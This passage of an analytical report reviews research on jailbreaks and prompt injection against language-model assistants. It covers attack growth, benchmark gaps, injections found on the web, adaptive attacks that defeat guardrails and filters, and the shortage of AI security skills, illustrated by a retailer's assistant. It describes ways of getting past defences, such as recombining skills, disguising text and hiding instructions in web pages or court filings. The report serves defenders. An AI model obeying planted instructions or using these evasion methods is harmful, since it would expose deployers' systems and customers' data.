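| Early 2025 | 183 | 1,397 | 235 | 16.8% | 1.3 |
| Late 2025 | 182 | 1,446 | 259 | 17.9% | 1.4 |
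| Early 2026 (to 10 April) | 259 | 1,752 | 357 | 20.4% | 1.4 |

Researchers claimed about ten new attacks a week in late 2025 and about 25 a week in early 2026. Part of the increase may come from how Promptfoo collects papers, since it publishes no inclusion criteria. Even ten a week would keep anyone who updates a scanner by hand very busy, but a system that writes tests automatically, like Jailbreak Foundry, could keep up.

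The share of mentions claimed as new fell from 26.9 percent in late 2023 to 14.7 percent a year later, and has since risen to 20.4 percent. Iyer and colleagues describe it as settling at around 18 percent. They overestimate when they infer that about a fifth of newly reported attacks extend their classification, because a new attack can belong to an existing type. The 1,133 new groups can't each have needed a type of their own, since there are only 401 types.

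The share of attacks claimed as new also depends on how many old attacks each paper discusses. Papers mentioned six attacks on average in late 2023 and eight a year later, presumably because there were more earlier attacks to compare with. This alone would have reduced the share, even if each paper had introduced as many new attacks as before. The number of new attacks per paper has stayed between 1.2 and 1.4 since early 2024, so most of the growth in new attacks comes from the growing number of papers.

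### New places to plant an instruction

The kinds of attack that researchers study have changed more than the rate at which new ones appear. In late 2023, 92 percent of distinct attacks aimed to make a model produce harmful text. By early 2026 that share had fallen to 74 percent, while the share that take over a system or its tools had grown from 5 to 16 percent. Papers described the attack as new in 31 percent of mentions of prompt injection, compared with 22 percent for jailbreaking.

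Attacks on agents seem to be new largely in where an attacker can plant an instruction. Of the 47 types of prompt injection in the classification, 19 involve agents and their tools, including messages that one agent sends to another. If the furniture retailer connected its assistant to a supplier's stock system, attackers would gain a new route even if they reused the wording of the planted lamp review. The retailer decides how many of these routes exist, though it can't influence how many jailbreaks researchers publish. That control supports the case for limiting what an assistant can reach.

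### What the standard tests leave out

Researchers usually test defences on benchmarks, fixed sets of attacks that anyone can rerun. To see how much these cover, Iyer and colleagues drew a grid of 24 cells. Its four rows are the attacker's aims: harmful text, control of a system, theft of information and disruption of service. Its six columns are the kinds of defence an attack can get round, such as training against persuasion or filters that look for disguised text.

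Three main benchmarks cover at most six of the 24 cells. HarmBench, which combines 510 harmful requests with 18 attack methods, covers four, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test agents with planted instructions and cover the same two cells as each other. Adding three more benchmarks didn't cover any more cells.

This is less serious than it sounds. The six cells contain about 80 percent of the types in the classification, and four of the 18 uncovered cells contain no published type. Many attacks in another column require access to the model's inner workings, which a visitor to the retailer's website doesn't have. The grid is also imprecise. The classification has no types in the cell for stealing information through planted instructions, even though two of the benchmarks test that attack and it is what happened to the customer who asked about the lamp.

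For the retailer, the most practical gap in the benchmarks is disruption of service. All six test what a model writes, but none measures how much computing it uses. Iyer and colleagues cite one attack that made reasoning models produce up to 46 times as many tokens while still answering correctly, and another that cut a service to 1 percent of its capacity with five requests a minute. If the retailer pays its provider by the token, an attacker could run up a large bill without the model writing anything a content filter would block.

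### Old skills in new combinations

The 401 types can't show whether recent attacks contain new ideas, because the team developed the classification from the same literature it then sorted. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2025) set a harder test by asking whether the ideas in jailbreaks published before a certain date could account for later ones.

The study began with 32 papers from November 2022 to November 2024. An automated process compared jailbreak prompts with the plain harmful requests behind them and extracted the "skills" the attacker had used. For example, two separately published attacks, PAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, both present a request as academic work. The process found 16,901 skills, many near-duplicates, and reduced them to a dictionary of about 397 basic ones, each with a name, a definition and an example.

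The technique, dictionary learning, represents each skill as a list of numbers, then searches for a small set of basic skills that can be combined to approximate all the others. A skill *s* is roughly *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*₃₉₇*p*₃₉₇, where each *p* is a basic skill, each *w* is the amount of that skill to include, and nearly all the *w*s are zero.

Dabas and colleagues built the dictionary only from attacks published before 15 August 2024, then tried to rebuild the skills in later ones. On average this took only five to seven basic skills. As they added more attacks to the dictionary, its ability to explain unseen skills improved and then levelled off. They conclude that new jailbreaks mostly recombine old skills and are becoming less novel.

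The date limit makes this better evidence than a classification drawn up afterwards, but the later attacks came from a period of about three months. The papers also stop in 2024, before much of the growth in research on agents, and cover only jailbreaks. Another problem is that a mixture of five to seven broad skills may resemble almost any persuasive message, including some that contain a new idea. Testing the same dictionary on ordinary sales letters would help show whether this is the case.

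The team then used the dictionary to train two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B. They applied several basic skills at once to a harmful request, for example asking for the answer as computer code while appealing to authority, and trained the models to resist the altered request. The aim was to teach the models the underlying tactics in many combinations, so that they wouldn't simply memorise known attacks.

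The trained models gave fewer harmful responses to unseen kinds of attack, without a sharp rise in refusals of harmless requests. A small open model trained this way did better than OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini on most families of attack, while refusing harmless requests about as often. Training on a wider range of skills helped. To resist attacks that combined several skills, models needed training examples that also combined several skills.

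This is encouraging for people who want providers to be responsible for defending against attacks, because a provider, unlike the retailer, can retrain its model. It is less useful to a company that sells filters, unless the same training works on the models inside them. The team also did not test planted instructions, which can succeed even when there is no harmful request for the model to refuse.

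### Flaws in products

Besides published methods, another measure of the threat is the number of flaws people find in actual products, which has also grown quickly. Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report from Trend Micro's TrendAI, counted 2,130 AI-related entries for 2025 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public list of known software flaws. That was 34.6 percent more than in 2024, while the list as a whole grew by 17.9 percent.

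Few of these entries describe a new way to manipulate a language model. From 2018 to 2025, 51.4 percent of AI-related entries concerned graphics processors and other hardware, including their driver software, and 20.4 percent concerned tools and applications for language models. Among the entries that specified a type of flaw, the most common was cross-site scripting, a web security problem that long predates chatbots, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser.

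The count also depends on how hard people look for flaws. It jumped from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, largely because Google had audited TensorFlow, its machine learning software. The recent growth is broader and follows the spread of agents. Entries for agents rose from 74 to 263 in 2025. That year, 95 entries concerned servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, up from almost none. Most of the flaws in these servers let an attacker inject commands or code. Ordinary security engineers know how to fix such flaws, so this part of the problem requires fewer AI specialists than the headline figure suggests.

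Bug bounty data cover attacks closer to those that worry the retailer. HackerOne (2025), which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, announced that valid reports of AI flaws had risen by 210 percent in a year and reports of prompt injection by 540 percent. But the number of customer programmes inviting AI testing had also risen, by 270 percent, to 1,121. If the figures cover the same period, AI reports per programme fell by about 16 percent, while prompt injection reports per programme rose by about 73 percent.

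A year later, HackerOne (2026) found that valid AI reports had grown by 222 percent over two years. If it counted the same way both times, nearly all of that growth came in the first year, and reports grew by only about 4 percent in the second. This could reflect a sharp slowdown or a change in categories. Each report describes a flaw in a particular product, so a hundred reports might describe the same old method that worked on a hundred chatbots.

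### What attackers use outside the laboratory

Criminals can use any attack that works, even one that isn't new enough for a researcher to write a paper about. Most evidence about attacks in real use concerns instructions planted on public web pages, because anyone can search for them.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection across 1.2 billion web addresses collected in October 2025. After checking the matches, they confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 instructions. Fifty-four templates accounted for 95 percent of them, and the most common one told a visiting model to produce random numbers.

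Most of the instructions in the main collection came from the websites' own operators, and many were intended to protect the site's content or detect automated visitors. Only 13 of the 15,387 were meant to extract secrets such as a system prompt. Instructions that ordinary users left in comments and forum posts made up less than 2 percent of the main collection.

The team tested 100 different instructions on 13 models that had been asked to summarise the page. Small models followed the instructions 8 percent of the time when they received the page as plain text, while closed commercial models followed them 0.6 percent of the time across all the formats tested. In six cases, a model flagged the malicious instruction but still followed it. The models had no tools, so the retailer can't use these rates to estimate how often such an instruction would make an agent send an email or issue a refund.

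The results look so repetitive partly because the researchers searched for known phrases, which turns up known kinds of attack. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that this method may miss disguised or unfamiliar ones. They also couldn't see pages behind a login, and a website can show one version of a page to a search program and another to an AI agent.

A Google team ran a similar search and reached a similar view of attackers' skill. Malicious instructions became 32 percent more common between November 2025 and February 2026, but most looked like experiments or pranks. The team didn't find significant numbers of the advanced data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers weren't yet using that research at scale. It expects this to change as agents become more valuable targets and automation makes attacks cheaper.

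There are already signs of more serious intent. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' threat research group Unit 42, describes 22 techniques that attackers had used on live sites to hide or phrase their instructions. In December 2025 the group reported a scam page for "military glasses" that contained hidden instructions for an AI system that reviews advertisements to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this kind of attack succeeding. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July the security company Zscaler found sites designed to make AI agents send cryptocurrency.

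Criminals may soon be able to attack generative AI with as little expertise as the organisations deploying it have. The security company Proofpoint found tools for planting instructions on sale in underground forums, though it described them as still experimental. Cybersecurity Dive gives the price as $150 a month.

Other attackers use no tools. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) describes lawyers in Brazil who put an instruction to the court's AI system into a petition. The system blocked the instruction. The paper also describes a man in Connecticut who hid white text in his court filings telling any AI reviewer to agree with him. The court found the text and withdrew his right to file electronically.

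These counts mostly cover cases that somebody noticed. If the planted lamp review worked and nobody noticed, it would appear in none of them. The evidence suggests that attackers mostly use simple, recycled methods where researchers can observe them, but it reveals much less about targeted attacks through private email or company documents.

### Whether a recombination is easier to stop

If Dabas and colleagues are right, toolmakers have a more manageable task than 25 new attacks a week would suggest, because they could cover a few hundred skills and treat most new papers as variations on them. The training courses would also stay useful for longer.

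But a filter has to classify the finished message, and an old skill can produce a message unlike any the filter's makers had seen. There are about 80 billion ways to choose five of the 397 basic skills. Most of these combinations would be useless to an attacker, but the attacker needs only one that works, and nobody can test them all, especially since each can be worded in many ways.

Such failures happen in practice. PIGuard stopped all of Ma and colleagues' original attacks but missed some of them after they were reworded. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that researchers used an unusual form of disguised text to get a planted instruction past the protection on Manus, an AI agent connected to email. The flaw has since been fixed. The attack would have added little to a dictionary of skills, because disguising text is one of the oldest tricks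 in this field, but this form of it was new enough to work.

Recombination therefore helps defenders who can act on the skill underlying an attack more than those who match its latest wording. It also suggests that defenders' work won't end when researchers run out of original ideas. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that prompt injection isn't a problem one can "solve" and move on from. A steady supply of variations would be enough to make that true.

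Most attackers the retailer faces will probably use old methods, because they take little effort and often work on unprotected systems. A scanner and a guardrail that cover the known types of attack could stop many of these attackers. But someone who has discovered that the assistant can issue refunds has a reason to keep trying, and needs only a new combination of known methods to get through.

### Evidence that would settle the question

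Researchers could repeat the *Adversarial Déjà Vu* test with newer attacks. They would fix the dictionary at the end of 2025, then try to use it to explain all attacks published in 2026, including those on agents. People who hadn't built the dictionary should judge the explanations, and researchers should run ordinary persuasive text through the same process for comparison. If the dictionary explained the new attacks well but the ordinary text badly, the case that new attacks recombine earlier techniques would be much stronger.

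That still wouldn't show whether recombinations are easier to block. To find out, someone would have to leave a guardrail unchanged for a year, test it against each month's new attacks, and record the results separately for attacks that combine old skills and attacks that use a new one. If the guardrail stopped recombinations nearly as often as the attacks its makers already knew, toolmakers could worry less about the number of new papers. If recombinations got through as often as attacks that use a new skill, the retailer would have little reason to be reassured that they weren't original.

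The largest gap in the evidence concerns criminals. Providers and guardrail companies see attempted attacks against thousands of deployers, and could publish how many they detect, how many succeed, and how long it takes criminals to start using a method after it appears in a research paper. If that takes a year, the retailer's suppliers have plenty of time to respond, but if it takes two days, a monthly update would be nearly useless. These companies also sell the defences, so an independent body such as AISI would need to check their figures.

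## Whether defences built on known attacks stop new ones

How often a guardrail needs updating depends on how well it stops attacks its makers have never seen. If a filter built on last year's attacks also stopped this year's, the furniture retailer could ignore the roughly 25 new methods that researchers publish each week. But a filter that stopped only close copies of known attacks would leave every deployer exposed to a new method from the day it appeared until someone updated the filter.

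Makers usually support their claims with a fixed test, in which they run a list of known attacks against the defence and report the share that succeed. Suppose the retailer's guardrail stops 990 of 1,000 such attacks. The resulting attack success rate of 1 percent is an average over attacks that other people wrote, mostly before the guardrail existed. But an attacker can keep changing a failed attack until something works. If *s*(*a*) is 1 when attack *a* succeeds and 0 when it fails, the fixed test estimates the mean of *s*(*a*) over the list, while the attacker gets the maximum of *s*(*a*) over everything they have time to try. The mean can be close to zero when the maximum is 1, as in this example, where the attacker needs only one of the ten attacks that got through.

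Tests whose attacks don't adapt to the defence can also overstate how well it works, because those attacks may resemble the ones its makers trained it on.

### Attacks missing from a filter's training

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works for the security company Zenity, tested how well a classifier detects malicious prompts from collections it was not trained on. Fomin gathered 18 public collections containing about 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts. The usual method is to train a classifier on part of every collection and test it on the rest. Fomin also trained it on all but one collection and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each collection. AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one, fell from 0.996 with the usual method to 0.912 with unfamiliar collections. On one collection of attempts to extract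 a password, accuracy fell from 99.5 to 79.4 percent.

Part of the reason may be that many collections contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can score well by recognising where a prompt came from. A separate classifier correctly identified the source collection 96.6 percent of the time. However, removing the 14 such shortcuts that Fomin found barely changed the results, and seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap.

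Finished products also performed unevenly. In the same study, Meta's LlamaGuard caught 97.4 percent of plain harmful requests, which Meta trained it to catch, but only 28.9 percent of jailbreaks and 27.4 percent of planted instructions. Another Meta filter, PromptGuard 2, caught 48.5 percent of the jailbreaks and 37.3 percent of the planted instructions. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) likewise found that LlamaGuard stopped 72 percent of plain unsafe prompts but did substantially worse when researchers disguised the same requests in ways it had not been trained on.

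A filter with a good average detection rate can still miss every attack of one kind. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) tested its filter on three unfamiliar kinds of attack. At its normal setting, the filter caught all 160 examples of two kinds and none of the 60 examples of the third. A more sensitive setting caught those 60 as well, but probably produced more false positives. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that newly written prompts got past open guardrails more often than standard jailbreaks did. However, the researchers wrote the new prompts themselves and may have favoured styles they expected to work.

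The best evidence of how a filter's performance changes over time comes from *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025). The study put 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from 2023 in date order and trained a detector on the first month. The share of jailbreaks the detector missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent over the next nine months, which a retailer might have tolerated. But it did much worse against GCG and AutoDAN, two automated methods unlike anything in the data. Even a version retrained every week caught only 14 percent of successful GCG attacks and 10 percent of successful AutoDAN attacks. If most new jailbreaks recombine old skills, as *Adversarial Déjà Vu* suggests, a filter may get worse slowly for months and then fail suddenly when a different kind of attack appears.

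### Attackers who adapt

None of these tests involved an attacker who was trying to beat the particular filter. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The defences worked by adding instructions to the prompt, training the model on known attacks, filtering, or running checks that depend on something the attacker doesn't know. In most of the tests, a program proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to write a better one. These attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, the success rate rose from 2 percent to 96 percent.

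The table shows how seven of the defences performed in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace used in many of the tests of CaMeL. The fixed attack is a standard wording supplied with AgentDojo. For the adapted attack, the program had up to 800 tries per scenario.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adapted attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, GPT-5 Mini | Adapted attack, GPT-5 Mini |
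|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

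With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, even with no defence, so it could not have helped a buyer choose between products. Against the adapted attacks, PromptGuard made no difference, while Spotlighting and PIGuard each cut the success rate from 75 percent to just under 50. The researchers think a larger budget would have raised those rates again. With Gemini, PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

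The team left out CaMeL and similar systems because their design would have blocked its attacks in most of the chosen scenarios. The results are therefore evidence against defences that try to recognise or resist an attack, but not against limiting an agent's powers.

The team also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to beat the defences. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the program attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69 percent. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try a scenario and the program had a single run. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the program beat the other two. The program used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, so a newer model might well match the best contestant.

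Defences for web-browsing agents did no better in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers built 360 web pages with malicious pop-ups to test ten defences for agents that see only the screen and 11 for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. With at most ten tries per page, attacks adapted to the defences succeeded about 92 percent of the time on average against both kinds of agent. SnapGuard, a detector, let through 15.9 percent of the original attacks on the second kind of agent and 80.6 percent of the adapted ones.

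SnapGuard was unusual in giving much protection before the new pages were adapted to defeat it. Most of the other defences had already failed on those pages. A detector called WARD-2B, for example, had stopped every attack in an older set of pop-ups, but 87 percent of the new ones succeeded against it on the second kind of agent, rising to 92 percent after adaptation. Most of its failure therefore came from the unfamiliar pages. The agents ran on a small open model, against which the pop-ups usually succeeded when there was no defence, so these rates are weak evidence about the strongest models. Anthropic reported a far lower rate for Fable 5.1 in its own test of operating a computer.

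### A filter that leaked nothing

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) did find a defence that survived a persistent attacker, though for a much easier task. The team placed three secrets, such as an access code, in a model's system prompt. An attacking program sent ten messages a round for up to 500 rounds to try to extract them, learning from the replies. The team tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks in all.

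Every individual defence that relied on the model to protect itself, for example by telling it never to reveal credentials, broke within 300 rounds. A filter on incoming messages broke after only 39. What held was ordinary code that compared each reply with the system prompt and blocked any reply containing text from it. The paper reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (It describes six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000, but none of them produced a leak.)

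The task suited this defence because the developers knew exactly which text had to stay secret, and the program that scored the attacks also searched for exact text. If the model had paraphrased a secret or written it in code, the filter would have let the reply through and the scorer would have recorded no leak. The result therefore shows that ordinary code can reliably find a known string, but not whether any secret got out in another form. The test was also limited to single-message attacks with no earlier conversation. The retailer could use such a filter to protect a password, but the filter couldn't recognise an undeserved refund. Keeping the password out of the prompt altogether would be safer, as Deep and colleagues recommend.

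The paper's main conclusion, that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, is a little too strong. When the team combined all the defences except the output filter, only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything. By the paper's scoring, even the worst of those leaks was too small to include one of the three secrets. Combining defences worked much better in this study than it did for Nasr and colleagues, who got past combinations of filters. Deep and several co-authors work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends its product.

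The study also shows that short tests can be misleading. One defence, which repeated its security rules at the start and end of the prompt, leaked only minor fragments in the first 25 rounds and held until round 277, when it failed abruptly.

### How quickly a defence recovers

A defence that misses a new attack may still be useful if its makers can repair it quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave a filter one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model wrote about 1,000 variations on each example, and the team retrained the filter on them. The success rate of the same strategies fell more than 240-fold, and that of altered versions the filter hadn't seen fell more than 15-fold. The average success rate across both tests was 1.3 percent with the generated variations and 12 percent without them. However, the researchers had chosen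 the altered versions in advance, and nobody studied the repaired filter for ways around it.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter in commercial use at Sangfor, a technology company that employs two of the authors. When staff find a new threat, they confirm it and supply at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Software then writes about 4,000 training examples, checks them and retrains the filter. The whole process takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. Between April and June 2026, the process dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack in a language with little training text, and staff took over.

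These times exclude the period before anyone notices the attack. They also don't measure whether a repair for one threat helps against the next, but Sangfor's test scores do. The scores combine missed attacks and false positives, with 100 as perfect. On requests disguised as mathematics, the original filter scored 58. It scored 69 after five updates for other threats and 97 after an update for this one. Each repair also worked on other examples of the same technique, including attacks that the team reproduced from other researchers' papers. This evidence suggests that each update protects mainly against one kind of attack, and that customers remain exposed to the next kind until somebody reports it.

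A hasty repair can also make a detector block too much. When Zhang and colleagues retrained WARD-2B on their malicious pages, the attack success rate on those pages fell to zero, but false alarms on pages with harmless pop-ups rose from about 1 percent or less to between 39 and 77 percent. Sangfor's update to its filter reduced false alarms on harmless role-play requests from 67 percent to under 2 percent without missing more attacks. Its training examples for the update included many harmless role-play requests, including all those the old filter had wrongly blocked, which may explain much of the difference between the two results.

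Some systems update without any human involvement. Piet and colleagues' detector labelled each week's prompts itself and retrained on those labels. It caught 99.7 percent of jailbreaks and blocked 0.1 percent of harmless prompts, which matched the result of retraining on correct labels. Without retraining, it caught 95.8 percent of jailbreaks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a filter that searches for new papers and attack collections every week or month and adds what it finds to its reference material. Sangfor keeps its human check because an attacker who could feed examples into the process might train the filter to let an attack through.

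The retailer would probably never collect 30 examples of a new attack alone. A supplier that watches traffic for thousands of customers could, which is a point in favour of both toolmakers and model providers, though somebody still has to be attacked first. Peng and colleagues say that rapid repair suits cases where each failure does little harm, but may be inadequate where a single failure is serious. A day's delay might cost the retailer a few £20 vouchers, but no update could recover a customer list that the assistant had already emailed to a stranger.

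### Whether real attackers have these advantages

A toolmaker could object that few people who attack a furniture shop have Google DeepMind's resources. Nasr and colleagues say they assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. When they tested filters, their program also received the filter's confidence score after each try. A visitor to the retailer's website would see only that a message had failed. The person who planted the lamp review would see even less, since the assistant reads the review in somebody else's conversation.

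The objection is weaker when it comes to time. When the program succeeded against a defended agent, it took a median of 14 to 46 tries with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38 to 110 with GPT-5 Mini. Zhang and colleagues allowed only ten tries. The contestants didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence, but they could see the agent's reasoning and actions, which most criminals can't.

Attackers can also practise on other systems. Zhang and colleagues took pages that had worked against one model and tried them, unchanged, on two others protected by the same defences. The pages succeeded more than 80 percent of the time in every combination. If the retailer uses a free guardrail, an attacker can download the same one and test messages against it without the retailer seeing the failed attempts.

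Limits on an attacker's access therefore protect deployers most when the guardrail is private, the attacker gets little feedback, and someone watches for repeated failures. Deployers get the least protection when a non-expert has installed a popular free filter with its standard settings and nobody reads the logs.

### Casual and determined attackers

Even Nasr and colleagues think filters are worth having, because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. Their competition shows why a defence can stop most casual attackers but few persistent ones. With MELON in place, between 0 and 2.4 percent of contestants' submissions succeeded, depending on the model. At 2.4 percent, an attacker who gives up after three tries has about a 7 percent chance of succeeding at least once, if the tries are independent. An attacker who makes 100 tries has about a 91 percent chance, and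 probably a higher one if they learn from their failures.

*Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024) found a similar pattern with a filter that had to block only one narrow subject. The public was invited to get past it, and six of more than 3,000 attempts worked. That record could be acceptable to a shop whose assistant could at worst write something rude, but not to a company whose assistant controlled the payroll.

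A guardrail that the retailer's supplier updates every week should stop most casual visitors. It probably won't stop a thief who wants refunds and is willing to spend the seven hours that AISI's expert needed on a well-defended model.

### A test with repairs between the attacks

Most published studies attack a defence once and stop, so they can't show whether a deployer who keeps repairing it would get ahead of attackers. A better test would run for several months on a retailer's realistic assistant with a private guardrail. One group of attackers would use public tools for an afternoon, and a more experienced group would have several weeks. Neither group would see more than a customer sees, and the organisers would close any account caught by the retailer's ordinary monitoring. Whenever someone got through, the guardrail's supplier would repair it and the same people would attack it again.

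The organisers would record how long each new break took, how much the attacker could have stolen before anyone noticed, and how many harmless requests the guardrail blocked after each repair. If the experienced group needed seven hours for the first break, 30 for the second and 200 for the third, while false positives stayed low, repairs based on known attacks would also be making new attacks harder, and a deployer with a good supplier could keep most thieves out. If every break took about seven hours, each repair would be stopping only the kind of attack it was made for. The retailer would then have to assume that somebody will get past the guardrail when deciding what the assistant may do.

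## How scarce the experts are and what deployers do without them

Somebody at the furniture retailer has to decide what the assistant may do, choose a guardrail and notice when it fails. If nobody there can do this, the remedy depends on the reason. The retailer may have advertised for an AI security expert and had no suitable applicants, which is a shortage of people. Its IT manager may be willing to do the job but lack an understanding of planted instructions, which is a shortage of skills. Or a good consultant may be available at a price the retailer can't or won't pay, which is a shortage of budget. A three-day course might be enough to train the IT manager, but it wouldn't help the retailer afford the consultant. Surveys often call all three a "skills shortage".

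### People, skills and budget

For years the best-known measure of the shortage was an estimate by ISC2, the certification body. Security Management's *Mind the Gaps* reports that in 2024, by ISC2's estimate, 5.5 million people worked in cybersecurity worldwide and organisations needed another 4.8 million. ISC2 calculated the gap by comparing the number of people at work with the number that security professionals said their organisations required. The gap therefore reflects the staff that security teams want more than the number of vacancies, since an employer may not intend to pay for those staff.

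ISC2 (2025) dropped the estimate from its next workforce study, a survey of 16,029 security professionals, because respondents had come to see skills shortages as a bigger problem than staff shortages. The share who thought their organisation had the right number of security staff rose from 30 to 34 percent in a year, but the share reporting critical or significant skill needs rose from 44 to 59 percent. The skills they named most often were AI (41 percent) and cloud security (36 percent).

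In the same study, 88 percent of respondents had seen at least one significant consequence of missing skills, but the consequences varied widely. About a quarter reported oversights in security procedures, and about as many reported misconfigured systems. A quarter said they lacked the time or resources to train staff, which seems more like a cause of missing skills than a consequence.

A lack of money accounts for much of the skills shortage. When ISC2 asked why teams lacked skills, 30 percent of respondents said their organisations couldn't find people who had them, and 29 percent said they didn't have the budget to hire enough people. Another 10 percent said their organisations had found suitable people but couldn't afford them.

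The security company Pentera got a very different answer when it asked 300 senior security leaders in the US specifically about securing AI. Half named a lack of internal expertise among their main obstacles and only 17 percent named budget, according to The Hacker News' *AI is Everywhere, But CISOs are Still Securing It with Yesterday's Skills* (2026), an article by a Pentera employee. Companies may be more willing to spend on AI security than on security in general, and senior leaders may be less aware of budget limits than their staff. Pentera also sells security testing, so it has reason to emphasise that its customers have money but lack expertise.

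SANS Institute's figure on missing skills is also easy to misread. Its survey made respondents choose whether "not having the right staff" or "not enough staff" was the bigger problem, and 60 percent of organisations chose the first. SANS Institute announced this as 60 percent saying that their teams lack the skills to defend against today's threats, but an organisation with a minor skills gap and no vacancies would have counted towards the 60 percent.

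Some evidence suggests that organisations are coping. ISC2 (2026) surveyed 995 security team leaders in six countries, including Japan, Germany and the US. Training budgets had risen at 73 percent of their organisations, and 94 percent of the leaders felt their training was keeping up with new technology or ahead of it. However, all of them were managers involved in that training, so they were partly assessing their own work.

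### What the labour market shows

The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025*, which mostly describes 2024, estimates that 143,000 people worked in cybersecurity and that the country was 3,800 short, down from 11,100 two reports earlier. The shortage figure is the annual shortfall in people entering the profession, so it can't be compared directly with ISC2's 4.8 million.

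Employers also posted 33 percent fewer jobs mainly concerned with cybersecurity in 2024, about 2,700 a month. Yet 49 percent of businesses lacked basic skills, such as setting up a firewall or detecting malicious software. Most of these businesses were probably not looking for specialists, since one would expect many more postings if they had been trying to hire and failing. The survey included firms with a single employee, and firms that small don't normally have a security department.

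Demand has since been stronger elsewhere. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) uses commercial data to show that job advertisements for cybersecurity roles in the G7 countries were 9.5 percent higher in the six months to March 2026 than a year earlier. In Ireland, 48 percent of firms surveyed by the industry group Cyber Ireland had open or unfilled security roles, and nearly a fifth of roles took at least six months to fill, according to The Irish Times' *The evolving cyber workforce and the gap between skills and demand*, an advertiser-supported report. Firms in Ireland might therefore have found hiring harder than those in the UK.

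### People who can defend generative AI

Hardly any of these figures count people who know how to defend a language model. The 41 percent in ISC2's study who named AI as a skill need may have meant different skills. When ISC2 asked which AI skills security professionals should develop, the most common answer was using AI to detect and respond to threats (42 percent), while 35 percent named defending AI models from attack. A team could meet much of its need for "AI skills" by learning to use a chatbot well, without learning how to test one.

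A more recent survey by the publisher O'Reilly suggests the same. Help Net Security's *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (2026) reports that only 7 percent of 209 security professionals said they had no skills gap, but just 11 percent were worried about prompt injection. The improvement they most often wanted was to get more out of the AI tools they already had. Most of the gaps they had in mind were therefore probably not in defending generative AI.

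Job advertisements give a slightly better idea of demand. In Cisco's data, employers asked for AI skills of some kind in 28.5 percent of cybersecurity postings, twice the share of a year earlier. Among postings that mentioned AI agents, 42 percent included a request for knowledge of how to secure AI models and 27 percent for experience in AI red teaming. These percentages don't show how many people employers want, but Cisco does give a count for one small speciality. It found 197 postings across the G7 in a year for forensic investigators with AI skills.

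Rob T. Lee, the head of research at SANS Institute, found more than 2,500 open postings for AI and machine learning security engineers in March 2026. British employers alone advertised more ordinary cybersecurity jobs than that in an average month of 2024. The occupation is therefore still small, but nobody has counted how many qualified people are looking for such jobs, so the postings don't show that there is a shortage.

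Pay is a less direct sign of scarcity. An AI red team specialist can earn up to $220,000 and the head of an AI governance team $240,000, according to SANS figures in ITPro's *AI is changing team structures in cybersecurity and creating new roles*. Few furniture retailers would pay that for someone to look after one assistant. However, Cisco reports that the median advertised salary in US cybersecurity postings that require AI skills was only 14.9 percent above the median for all cybersecurity postings. A severe general shortage would probably have produced a larger gap, though the few people who can find new attacks may be much harder to hire than the median suggests.

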